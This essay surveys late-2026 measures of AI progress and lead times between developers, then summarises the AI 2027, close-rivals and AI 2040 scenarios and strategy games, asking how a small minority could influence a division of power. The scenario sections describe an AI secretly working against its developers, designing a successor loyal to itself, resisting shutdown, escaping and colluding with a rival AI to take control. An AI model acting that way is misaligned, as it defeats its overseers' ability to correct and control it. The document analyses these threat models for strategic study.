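By December 2026, people had measured in several ways how fast AI was improving and how far apart its developers were. The measurements consistently show that AI is improving quickly and that several companies are close together. Depending on the measurement, progress has recently become seven times as fast, twice as fast, or hardly any faster.

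### The pace of improvement

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, combines many tests into a single score, on a scale where OpenAI's GPT-5, from August 2025, gets 150. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024, when OpenAI released the first reasoning models, which work through a problem in writing before they answer. Models without this ability improved by about 6 points a year. The pace changed in 2024, and the best scores have followed a straight line from then to the summer of 2026. Epoch AI also looked for the 2024 change in four separate measures and found no sign of it in one, a coding test that allows five attempts and no outside tools.

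METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI, times people on a large set of tasks to measure how long a task AI can complete. That length had been doubling every four months, or growing eightfold a year. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) updated these measurements for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR also asked models to design new tests of AI, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. Deciding what to study is part of AI research, so poor judgment could slow a takeoff even if AI does all the coding.

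The sevenfold figure comes from an earlier stage of training. In pretraining, a model learns to predict the next word, or part of a word, in a vast body of text. Its loss measures how badly it predicts. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". The model sees the first three words and gives each possible next word a probability. The loss is the average, over a whole text, of

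−ln(probability of the word that actually came next)

If the model gives "chocolate" a probability of 25%, its loss on that word is 1.39. At 50%, the loss is 0.69.

In November 2026, OpenAI's chief scientist published the company's loss record in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki 2026). The record covers 13 models, all tested on a fixed sample of OpenAI's own code that they had not seen in training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham 2026), written for METR, fits two straight lines to the record. Loss fell by 0.022 a year until February 2026 and by 0.156 a year afterwards, about seven times as fast. This means that the typical probability a model gives to the right word used to grow by about 2% a year (from 50% to 51%, say) and now grows by about 17% a year (from 50% to 58%).

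This doesn't mean that AI as a whole is improving seven times as fast. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that loss barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, which came out almost three years apart. Yet GPT-5.2 scores 27 points higher on Epoch AI's index. Most of that gain came from later stages of training, especially reinforcement learning, in which a model practises tasks and receives a reward when it succeeds. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, reports that GPT-4o and o3 also had about the same loss but capability scores of 127 and 149.

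In *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, Ivanov tried to measure how much AI progress is not reflected in loss. Among open-weight models, which anyone can download, newer models outperformed older ones with the same loss. This improvement was about half as fast as that of the best open-weight models. Ivanov wasn't sure that the same holds for the leading companies' models. If it does, loss reflects roughly half of AI progress.

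The slow years before 2026 may also make the recent fall in loss look more dramatic than it is. gw (2026) argues in *gw's Shortform* that OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, then solved the problem and applied two years of accumulated research at once. If so, part of the fall is a one-time gain from that accumulated research. The sample of code is also small, and the philosopher Toby Ord has suggested that the way OpenAI measured loss may have produced the curve's shape. Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026) reports that METR's researchers have suggested another explanation, that models differ in how well they use extra output. This might explain why loss breaks with its past trend but broader indices don't.

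There is better evidence that overall progress has roughly doubled in speed, but it comes from a single company. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) drew on internal data and staff interviews. Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) reports the assessment's main conclusion, that capabilities are advancing about twice as fast as they did between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times.

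*前OpenAI研究员改口* (2026), from the Chinese news site 凤凰网, reports that Anthropic's internal index rose by about 15 points a year before October 2025 and by about 29 afterwards, or 1.9 times as fast. Other assumptions about how hard the tests are gave ratios from 1.1 to 2.9, and a ratio of 1.1 would mean almost no acceleration. METR guessed that AI's own work on AI research accounts for about 80% of the extra speed. Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, so outsiders can't check that guess.

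A late-2026 entry in *nostalgebraist's Shortform* (2024), by a pseudonymous blogger, offers a less dramatic explanation. OpenAI's models began to improve about twice as fast in 2024, when the company introduced reasoning, and Anthropic's did the same in late 2025. Anthropic may simply have had the same one-time speedup later. If so, it would be a mistake to expect another doubling soon. METR had access to evidence that nostalgebraist did not, which is a reason to give its view more weight, but a recent doubling at one company is still much less than a sevenfold acceleration everywhere.

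### The gap between developers

Companies speed up at different times, so the lead moves between them. On 28 October 2026, the testing firm Artificial Analysis announced in *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* that a Google model open only to selected users now ranked first on its index. Three weeks later, in *Google continues to accelerate its release cadence with Gemini 4 Neon*, it ranked Google's newest model third, behind Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 and OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra.

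Epoch AI's index shows similar changes. Google took the lead from OpenAI in November 2025 and lost it 23 days later. Anthropic took it in June 2026 with Claude Fable 5, which scored 0.8 points more than OpenAI's best model. That is about three weeks of progress at 14 points a year. Each score could be wrong by about three points either way, so the two companies were practically level.

Chinese developers are further behind, though not by much. One way to estimate their lag is to find, for each new best Chinese model, when a developer elsewhere first released a model that scores higher on the same index.

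| Best Chinese model | Released | First model with a higher score | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | January 2025 | o1, December 2024 | 1 month |
| Qwen3-235B Thinking | July 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 3 months |
| Kimi K2 Thinking | November 2025 | o3, April 2025 | 7 months |
| Kimi K2.6 | April 2026 | Gemini 3 Pro, November 2025 | 5 months |
| Kimi K3 | July 2026 | GPT-5.4 Pro, March 2026 | 4 months |

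These lags are rough estimates. The margin of error on Kimi K3's score alone allows for anywhere from three to seven months. But the lags behind the leaders haven't grown steadily, even as AI has improved a great deal.

Raschka made a more recent estimate in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (December 2026), using Artificial Analysis's scores. Open-weight models are ones anyone can download and run. The best of them, China's Kimi K3.1 Pro, was about three months behind the best models that companies sell access to. The best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was about six months behind. In October, Epoch AI estimated in *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* that the lag in cybersecurity was six to seven months.

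The cybersecurity figure probably matters more for control, since the Lag-Attack-Defense model concerns how long a rival would be exposed to an attack, and hacking is a kind of attack AI can already carry out. The general figure matters more for diffusion. A group with 1% support can download a model about as good as the best one on sale three months earlier, and no company or government can take the copy back, though the group would still need chips to run it.

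### Models the public has not seen

All these lags compare models that people outside the companies can use. Axios reported in *Anthropic, OpenAI employees fear models are too unsafe to release* (November 2026) that Anthropic and OpenAI have models far more powerful than their public ones, and that these were hard to contain or control in internal tests. OpenAI's loss record includes one such model, which predicts code better than GPT-6.2 Astra.

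Epoch AI's data include an example of a misleading public ranking. On 28 May 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.8, which scored slightly lower than a model OpenAI had released twelve weeks earlier. Twelve days later, Anthropic released Fable 5 and took the lead. A model like that takes longer than twelve days to develop, so Anthropic must already have been much closer to OpenAI in May than its public models suggested.

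The lag that matters for control is roughly

public lag + the leader's unreleased lead − the follower's unreleased lead

Suppose the follower's best public model is three months behind the leader's, and the leader has a private model four months ahead of its own public one. The real lag is seven months if the follower has no unreleased progress, and three if it is also hiding four months' worth. If it is hiding eight, the follower is a month ahead. Companies seldom publish the figures needed to work out the lag, as Kaplan (2026) remarked in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* when he released Anthropic's loss record in December. The two companies' loss records aren't enough either, because, as Mowshowitz notes, models that divide text into fragments differently get different losses on the same text.

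Secrecy could also make deals harder. Each company knows about its own hidden model but not its rival's, so both may overestimate their chances of winning. In Forethought's bargaining model, two sides that were each 95% sure of winning could not agree on any division. Pachocki acknowledged that publishing OpenAI's record gives competitors a clearer picture of where it stands, but thought the need for shared safety measures outweighed that disadvantage. Such openness might also bring rivals' estimates of their odds closer together.

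The lag between publicly released models may soon become even less useful as a measure of the lead. Axios reported that staff at Anthropic and OpenAI were debating whether to keep future models for internal use only. If the leaders stopped releasing their best models, followers would appear to catch up while falling further behind. Followers would also be unable to train on those models' answers, which is one of the main ways AI capabilities now spread.

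### Who has the chips

A follower can copy or steal a model much more quickly than it can build data centres. In *Trends in AI Supercomputers*, Pilz and colleagues (2025) studied the large AI computers they could identify. They found that the United States had a share of computing capacity close to the Council of Economic Advisers' figure of 74%, and that China was second with about 15%. Companies owned about 80% of the capacity, up from 40% in 2019. These figures are more than a year old and leave out computers that their owners kept secret.

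On these numbers, the United States has about five times as much computing power as China. If China stole the best American model on the day it was finished, its lag in models would drop to zero, but it could run only a fifth as many copies, or train a successor with a fifth as much computing power. The forecasting group AI Futures Project thinks China could probably steal the recipe for training an AI that could replace human researchers, and perhaps the finished model too.

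A national total is less useful for judging whether one company could win alone, since several rival companies share the American chips. How each company divides its computing power between its own use and the public's also matters a great deal. Mowshowitz quotes the forecaster Peter Wildeford's rough guess that AI companies can put about 10,000 times as much computing power behind their own models as ordinary users can. Two organisations with the same model could therefore get very different amounts of work out of it.

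### Forecasts of the takeoff

Whether a lag of a few months would matter depends on how much progress the leader could make in that time. Davidson and Houlden (2025), in *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be?*, considered an explosion in which AI improves only software and the supply of chips stays fixed. They estimated about a 60% chance that it would produce more than three years of AI progress in less than one year, and about a 20% chance that it would produce more than ten years of progress in that time.

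They simulated many possible futures from three uncertain inputs: how much faster software research becomes when AI first takes it over completely, how quickly new ideas get harder to find, and how far software can improve before it reaches its limits. They acknowledged that much of this was guesswork. A small change in the second input can turn a gradual transition into an abrupt one. Suppose software efficiency doubles in the first month. If each later doubling takes 20% less time than the one before, ten doublings, or about a thousandfold improvement, take four and a half months. If each takes 20% longer, the same improvement takes 26 months.

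Past progress may make software research look more productive than it would be without new chips. Some new methods help only in very large training runs, so part of their apparent benefit comes from the growth in computing power. Davidson (2026), in *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, gives an invented example of a method that improves efficiency 1.1-fold in small runs and 4-fold in runs 100,000 times larger. He concludes that the effect counts only slightly against a software intelligence explosion, because companies probably measure their progress every few months, before their computing power has grown much.

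The AI Futures Project, which includes Kokotajlo, expects a takeoff very soon. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (November 2026) that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slowed down. At roughly that point, a company would rather lose all its human researchers than do without AI. They gave a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to do all white-collar work would follow before 2028. If both arrived in 2027, AI would go from matching researchers to outdoing nearly every office worker in less than a year. This part of the AI transition would then be abrupt, even if robots and factories took much longer.

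Lifland and colleagues started their forecast from METR's findings at Anthropic. If progress is about 1.9 times as fast as before and AI accounts for 80% of the extra 0.9, then AI alone has made progress about 1.7 times as fast. Three months earlier, the chance of a speed-up that large by November had been below 4% even in the most aggressive version of their model. They therefore kept only the simulated futures that matched the new figure, so they would have discarded more than 9,600 of every 10,000 runs. In the remaining runs, the median date for the superhuman researcher was February 2027.

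Simpler methods gave later dates. If the recent rate of progress continues without accelerating further, the superhuman researcher arrives in the second half of 2027. Extrapolating from employees' own reports of how much AI helps them gives mid-2028. These methods agree fairly well, but several rely on recent data from Anthropic, so they are not independent. If nostalgebraist is right that Anthropic was only catching up, several would be wrong for the same reason.

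The group has often revised its forecasts. In April 2026, *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Kokotajlo's median date for AI that can replace a company's programmers from late 2029 to the middle of 2028. In August, *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) changed how the model makes that forecast. This hardly moved the date, but a much larger change followed three months later.

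Others have also moved towards shorter forecasts. Christiano had long argued for a slow takeoff, but Mowshowitz (2026) reports in *Quickly, There's No Time* that Christiano now expects very rapid progress very soon, thinks AI could take over within six to twelve months, and wants a pause. A takeover that soon would leave no time for the four-year doubling of world output in Christiano's original test. Mowshowitz puts the chance of a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 at somewhat below 50%, and thinks some people are overreacting to METR's report.

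Larger surveys have produced much more cautious forecasts. In the first results from the Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (2025), experts gave on average a 23% chance of rapid progress by 2030, in which AI would do years' worth of research in days or weeks. They gave a 28% chance of slow progress, in which AI would remain a useful assistant. The economists whom Karger and colleagues surveyed expected only modest economic growth even from very capable AI.

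In *AI wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026), Benjamin Todd compared 18 months of forecasts with what happened. He found that the general public and superforecasters, people with excellent records on other subjects, underestimated AI the most. AI experts did better but were still too cautious, and company leaders were slightly too optimistic. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to reach a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026. By Todd's count, the two companies reached $100 billion in July. Todd himself predicted that models would score 32% on a hard mathematics benchmark by the end of the year, and they reached 94% by September.

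The boldest forecasts have sometimes predicted faster progress than occurred. In *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) compared events with their scenario AI 2027, in which AI goes from automating all coding to superintelligence within a year. By early 2026, measurable progress was about 65% as fast as they had predicted, a figure they later raised to 75%. At 65%, the one-year takeoff would last about a year and a half.

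This record gives good reason to expect progress sooner than the surveys suggest. It is weaker evidence about a takeoff, because revenue and test scores can exceed every forecast without AI research starting to accelerate by itself. Nobody has yet been able to check the accuracy of a forecast of how long a takeoff lasts.

### Could three months be worth thirty years?

Kokotajlo's yardstick for a decisive lead between great powers was thirty years of progress. A three-month lead would contain that much only if progress ran 120 times faster than usual (360 months ÷ 3), and a seven-month lead only if it ran about 51 times faster.

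| Pace compared with usual | Progress in a three-month lag | Progress in a seven-month lag |
|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 6 months | 14 months |
| 10 times | 2.5 years | 5.8 years |
| 51 times | 13 years | 30 years |
| 120 times | 30 years | 70 years |

The first row is close to METR's estimate for Anthropic. Davidson and Houlden thought an explosion had about a one-in-five chance of averaging more than the second row's pace over a year. On these figures, none of today's public lags comes close to thirty years.

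But progress could be much faster than the yearly average for part of that year. If the pace were 10 times the usual rate in the first month, 20 times in the second and 40 times in the third, a three-month lag would contain almost six years of progress instead of two and a half. The unreleased models could also make the real lag longer than three months.

Other omissions make the comparison overstate the leader's advantage. It assumes the lag stays at three months while progress speeds up, the mistake that led Kokotajlo to withdraw his original argument. If copying speeds up as much as research, a 120-fold speedup shrinks a three-month lag to less than a day, and the leader is still only three months of ordinary progress ahead. Kokotajlo's thirty years of progress also included new ships, guns and factories, while today's measurements cover software. An AI company could make thirty years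 of progress in algorithms before anyone had built a new power station.

It is also unclear what counts as a usual year. Davidson and Houlden counted in years of recent AI progress, and ten of those might bring more change than thirty years of shipbuilding did. A lead of much less than thirty years could also be decisive if it made one very effective attack possible, as Sotala suggested.

At the end of 2026, AI is improving rapidly and no developer has a visible lead of more than a few months. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google keep overtaking one another, and Chinese companies are close behind. If the companies' owners think the odds are as even as they look in the public rankings, they should have a lot to gain from agreeing now on how to divide the future. The 1% group has several companies and at least two governments to approach, but if the AI Futures Project is right, the group may have only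 a year or so before one of them has AI that does its research without people.

These measurements show much less about whether a leader could take control. A company could stay first on every index and still depend on rivals' factories, its own government's permission and the restraint of states with nuclear weapons. No one can use a model's loss on a sample of code to estimate how long it would take to find those states' submarines.

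## Scenarios and strategy games: how a division is imagined to happen

Measurements of AI progress can't show how governments, companies and AIs would treat one another once a lead began to matter, so several groups have explored this by writing stories or having people act it out in games. Writing down who does what in which month may reveal steps that don't fit together or choices that everyone had overlooked. It shows much less about how likely the story is. If a story has ten steps, and each has an 80% chance of following from the one before, the chance that all ten happen is about 11%. The European think tank CFG offers its own AI scenarios as a way to find critical decisions, not as predictions.

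### AI 2027: a few months and a few people

The best-known story of an abrupt transition is *AI 2027*, by Kokotajlo, Alexander and colleagues (2025). They started from the present, repeatedly asked what would happen next, and threw away many drafts. The story centers on OpenBrain, an invented American company, and DeepCent, its Chinese rival, which steals one of OpenBrain's models in February 2027.

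The AI Futures Project's *AI 2027* describes AI matching the best human programmers in March 2027 and far surpassing people at every mental task by December. It says the year's progress could plausibly go up to five times faster or slower, so it might take only ten weeks, or it might take five years, which would count as a gradual transition.

The story splits into two endings in October. DeepCent is two months behind, and OpenBrain's researchers have found signs that their best model, Agent-4, is secretly working against them. A committee of company leaders and government officials must decide whether to keep using it. The vote is 6–4, and it goes a different way in each ending.

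If the committee carries on, Agent-4 designs a successor loyal to Agent-4. DeepCent falls three months behind, and China offers unprecedented concessions in return for a pause. OpenBrain's leaders see no reason to stop while they are winning, and the President agrees. December, about two months after the vote, is probably the last month when people could still have kept control of their future. The American and Chinese AIs then reach a deal between themselves. In 2029 they design a joint successor, which both governments welcome as a way to guarantee a peace treaty. It kills humanity in 2030 and spreads through the solar system.

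OpenBrain's lead never gives it control, because the leading AI doesn't serve the company. In September 2027, OpenBrain makes a year's worth of algorithmic progress every week. At that pace, a three-month lead amounts to about 13 years of progress, which might have been enough to defeat China. In the discussion of *Vitalik's Response to AI 2027*, Kokotajlo pointed out that in this ending humanity never learns how to make an AI loyal to anyone. The 1% group therefore couldn't have protected itself by running its own AI.

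In the AI Futures Project's scenario, if the committee votes to slow down, OpenBrain goes back to weaker models that its researchers can understand, and its lead starts to shrink. In November, the President makes the other leading American companies sell OpenBrain most of their computing power, which raises its share of the world total from 20% to 50%, five times DeepCent's share. DeepCent still catches up by December, but the extra computing power puts OpenBrain slightly ahead again by February 2028. In July, nine months after the vote, the two sides' superintelligent AIs divide space.

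DeepCent's AI wants to gather power and computers and work on interesting research problems forever. It doesn't care about China at all, and secretly offers to betray it. OpenBrain's AI, which is loyal to its American masters, gets most of space because its side is stronger. DeepCent's AI gets the rest, and would let the United States overthrow the Chinese government in return for a few extra percent. To enforce the deal, the two AIs design a third one, along with chips that can run nothing else. OpenBrain's AI reports all this to the White House, but everyone else hears only about a peace treaty.

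So more than a billion Chinese people have no say over space, while an AI whose aims no human shares gets part of it because it is backed by computers and weapons. Americans elect a new president four months after the division, without knowing that it has happened. The 1% group would have missed its chance without knowing it had one.

The fate of America's part of space depends on the committee, by now a group of 10 to 20 executives and officials. The scenario leaves open whether the committee keeps its power or gives it up to Congress and eventually to the public, but the AI Futures Project thinks the members would probably have settled this among themselves in 2028. It summarises the ending as a takeover by the committee, but one that is largely good for the world.

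A small minority would be much more likely to have a member in Congress than on a small committee, so it would matter to them which one received the handover. If 1% of candidates hold the minority's view and members are chosen at random, a committee of 20 has an 18% chance of including at least one person who holds it. Congress, with 535 members, has a 99.5% chance.

In both endings, the main argument against slowing down is that DeepCent is so close. A company with a two-year lead could have stopped for a year and stayed ahead. A small lead should make bargaining easier, but here it also makes both sides rush through the period when they could have bargained.

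### A variant with closer rivals

By early 2026, several American companies were competing for first place, which AI 2027 had not assumed. The AI Futures Project's *What Happens When Superhuman AIs Compete for Control?* (2026) keeps AI 2027's dates but puts two more American companies only a month behind OpenBrain. It also has Agent-4 resist attempts to shut it down. In AI 2027, Agent-4 simply gave up, which Kokotajlo admitted was a flaw. Writing out a whole story helps to expose this sort of mistake.

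This time Agent-4 escapes, offers its services to dozens of governments and allies with China's leading AI. Together they gain control of many weapons, but they estimate only a 10% chance of taking over the world. In December 2027 they offer a settlement to the best American AI, which is loyal to the United States. China's AI gets 50% of space, Agent-4 gets 25%, and the United States and its allies get 25%.

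This is a remarkably bad deal for the stronger side. In Forethought's logarithmic bargaining model, a country with a 90% chance of winning would insist on about 40%, but that model doesn't count deaths from war. The American AI wants to avoid a war that would kill many people, and its opponents hardly mind one, so they can demand far more than their strength would justify. The 1% group would be open to the same pressure, since it also cares about lives.

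The author first tried an ending without a jointly designed AI to enforce the deal, and then one in which such an AI protected the interests of many nations. Both ran into problems, so the story ends much as AI 2027 does. The author wasn't sure whether this reflected the real situation or a lack of imagination. Since the story borrows the enforcing AI from AI 2027, the similar endings are weak evidence that events would turn out this way.

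### Treaties in strategy games

Players in a strategy game, unlike someone writing a scenario, at least haven't already chosen the ending. AI 2027 drew on about 25 tabletop exercises, in which players take the parts of the main actors and decide what to do as events unfold. Kokotajlo thought the variant's few months of upheaval followed by a grand treaty were a bit too fast and too optimistic, but he took them seriously because such things happen quite often when his team runs these exercises.

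The organisers of another game, Intelligence Rising, have seen something similar. Its players run governments and AI companies while the technology advances. In 2024, Gruetzemacher, Avin and colleagues described what facilitators had learned from 43 games over four years. Players repeatedly reached international agreements but struggled to make them robust. Races between teams were destabilising, and an unexpected crisis could change the course of a game.

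This is useful evidence that people often see the point of a deal after spending a few hours facing the alternatives, but much weaker evidence that governments would make one. Players can sign a treaty in an afternoon without taking it to a parliament, and the organisers decide whether an inspection works or an attack succeeds. People who agree to spend a day on such a game may also be more worried about AI than the average minister.

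The choice of roles matters too, because if every player speaks for a government or a company, nobody has a reason to ask for what the 1% group wants. Organisers could add a team that has 1% of the votes and no data centres, and that wants distant galaxies, to see whether the other teams ever choose to bargain with it.

### AI 2040: ten years to negotiate

In July 2026, the same group, the AI Futures Project, published *AI 2040*, a deliberately gradual story in which the American and Chinese governments delay superintelligence from 2030 to 2040. It is a recommendation, not a prediction. According to an interview with Kokotajlo (Rodriguez and Cox, 2026), the authors think there is a 5% to 20% chance that something like this will happen. Even then, Kokotajlo puts the risk of total catastrophe at about 15%.

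*Introducing Plan A* (2026), by a writer who contributed to both scenarios, explains how the delay works. Plan A assumes that the United States makes only good decisions, but that every other country follows its own interests. China agrees to the deal partly because it is losing the race and would prefer an enforced tie.

The two countries take control of the supply of new AI chips, which only a few factories can make, and trace about 98.5% of the existing ones through sales records and the enormous power use of data centres. They move these chips to sites that both can inspect. Either country might still hide the other 1.5%, but by the scenario's calculations, a secret project with so few chips would need more than a decade to gain a decisive strategic advantage.

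From the early 2030s, both countries raise a shared limit on AI capabilities at the same pace, and people everywhere can use the results. In the middle of the decade they stop raising it, at about the level of the most gifted humans, and set huge numbers of AIs at that level to work on making smarter ones safe. In about 2040, when governments are confident that this work has succeeded, they give AIs the final say over things like nuclear weapons. Superintelligence follows soon afterwards, though the AIs could choose to wait much longer.

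The plan deliberately keeps the two powers close together. If the American economy grew by 150% a year and China's by 100%, the United States would gain a ninefold advantage in ten years, so each country limits its growth to one doubling a year. AI companies also have to publish their research, which lets others catch up. In the bargaining models' terms, the odds stay near even for a decade, and most of the surplus that both sides could share remains available. American voters choose a president in 2032 and again in 2036, whereas in the slowdown ending of AI 2027 they have no chance to do so between the committee's vote and the division of space.

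The ten-year figure reflects several reasons to finish within a few decades at most. *Introducing Plan A* argues that arms treaties tend to break down, that hidden projects catch up in the end, and that cheaper chips eventually put dangerous AI within almost anyone's reach. Kokotajlo would let the pause continue until researchers solved the safety problem.

If an agreement to delay broke down, the result could be worse than no delay. Rodriguez and Cox report Kokotajlo's concern that rivals who went back to racing might have 10 or even 100 times as much computing power as when they stopped, which would make the transition even more abrupt. If the agreement collapses, the plan therefore calls for destroying the data centres built since it began. Nobody could destroy published research, however, so rivals would still start with better methods than before.

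A reader of the AI Futures Project's announcement doubted that presidential candidates would accept the idea of a race to superintelligence by 2028. The reader thought that if they did, they would be more likely to take over the AI companies than to regulate them. That would leave the best AI with one government, which the plan tries to avoid.

Even if everything goes well, the 1% group's position weakens in some ways during the delay. By 2036 or 2037, only 8% of Americans have paid jobs, so the group has little labour to withhold, though its members still have votes and a generous state income. Countries other than the United States and China take part mostly as observers, so a movement whose supporters live mainly in Brazil would have to win over Washington or Beijing.

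### Who would own the galaxies?

AI 2040 discusses space in an epilogue and a supplement. Its authors moved this material out of the main story because they feared that descriptions of auctions for galaxies would put off policymakers in Washington.

In the epilogue, people receive claims to distant resources and may sell them. Those who were already rich before AI overtook people can buy other people's galaxies. Those who sell stay rich by 2026 standards but own very little of the universe. People who behaved altruistically receive 10% of the resources. General rules forbid slavery and torture. The supplement suggests enforcing property rights through the idea that Forethought developed into its nightwatchmen.

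One critic objected in July 2026 that this would make the wealth differences of a single decade permanent. A thousand galaxies contain about a thousand times as much usable energy as one, so if energy limits how long people can live, the owner of a thousand could live about a thousand times as long as the owner of one. The critic also thought the prospect would do harm now, because people who expect to keep whatever they hold when AI arrives have a strong reason to grab as much as they can first and to oppose any safety measure that delays its arrival.

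The authors accept that their arrangement is unequal, but think large-scale redistribution is politically unrealistic. They also meant the details as an illustration, and think that by then people should mostly let trustworthy AIs work out such questions. The critic replies that nobody would need to redistribute anything, because governments could give everyone a share and forbid its sale, as many already do with organs and pension rights.

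A ban on sales would protect people who might otherwise sell too cheaply, but it isn't obviously best for the 1% group. A ban would keep the group's share at exactly 1%, when its members might otherwise hold on to their own claims and buy more. Suppose half of all people sell, and the group has 0.2% of the world's wealth. If its members spend the same fraction of their wealth on galaxies as other buyers do, the group ends up with about 1.1% of the total. If they spend ten times as large a fraction, it ends up with about 2%. They gain only if they are financially comfortable enough not to sell their own claims first. The supplement considers a waiting period before anyone may sell, which would help them.

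*On Owning Galaxies* argues that the whole discussion is misguided, because expecting today's property rights to survive the AI transition shows a severe lack of imagination. In *AI 2040*, those rights survive because obedient AIs enforce them, so a group should probably worry about who instructs those AIs before worrying about the rules of sale.

The supplement's most promising idea for minorities is to give out 10% of resources now, 10% in a century, 10% in a millennium and so on. A group that got nothing in the first round could try again in the second, when 90% would still be undivided. The critic suggested something similar, with a new shell of space every thousand light years. The number of chances to get a share would depend on the rules, not on the speed of the transition.

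Somebody would have to stop people from taking the other 90% early, and from making thousands of copies of themselves before each new round. If defenders have the advantage in space, anyone who took territory early might be impossible to remove. So the powers would have to agree on the whole schedule, and on how to enforce it, before the first ships left. Even with staged rounds, one decision matters more than any other, and the ten-year delay gives people time to argue about it first.

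### What the stories assume about minorities

The table counts time from October 2027, when people could still change course, or, for AI 2040, from the start of the delay.

| Story | Time to influence the result | Who divides space | What the 1% group could hope for |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI 2027, race | About 2 months | Two AIs that nobody controls | Nothing |
| AI 2027, slowdown | 9 months | One AI loyal to America's leaders and one loyal to nobody | A 10% to 18% chance of an ally on the committee |
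| Close rivals | About 2 months | One AI loyal to the United States and two loyal to nobody | An ally in the American government, which gets a quarter |
| AI 2040 | About 10 years | Governments and the AIs that advise them | Claims of its own, perhaps 1% before any trades |

The gradual story is by far the best for the group, but speed accounts for only part of the difference. AI 2040 also assumes that the United States acts wisely and that AIs end up doing what people want. If a committee of 20 had kept control throughout the ten years, the group might have had the same 18% chance as in the slowdown ending. A nine-month transition could have given the group 1% if governments had already promised everyone a claim and their AIs had kept the promise. A pair of stories that differed only in speed would be more informative.

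AI 2040 also leaves open who will choose the AIs' values. *Introducing Plan A* predicts that each country will either give its AIs the country's own values or let companies and individuals choose, and that the AIs will then bargain over any conflicts. The 1% group may have no AI to bargain for it if each country chooses one set of values by majority vote, but if every person can choose, about 1% of the AIs will bargain on its behalf.
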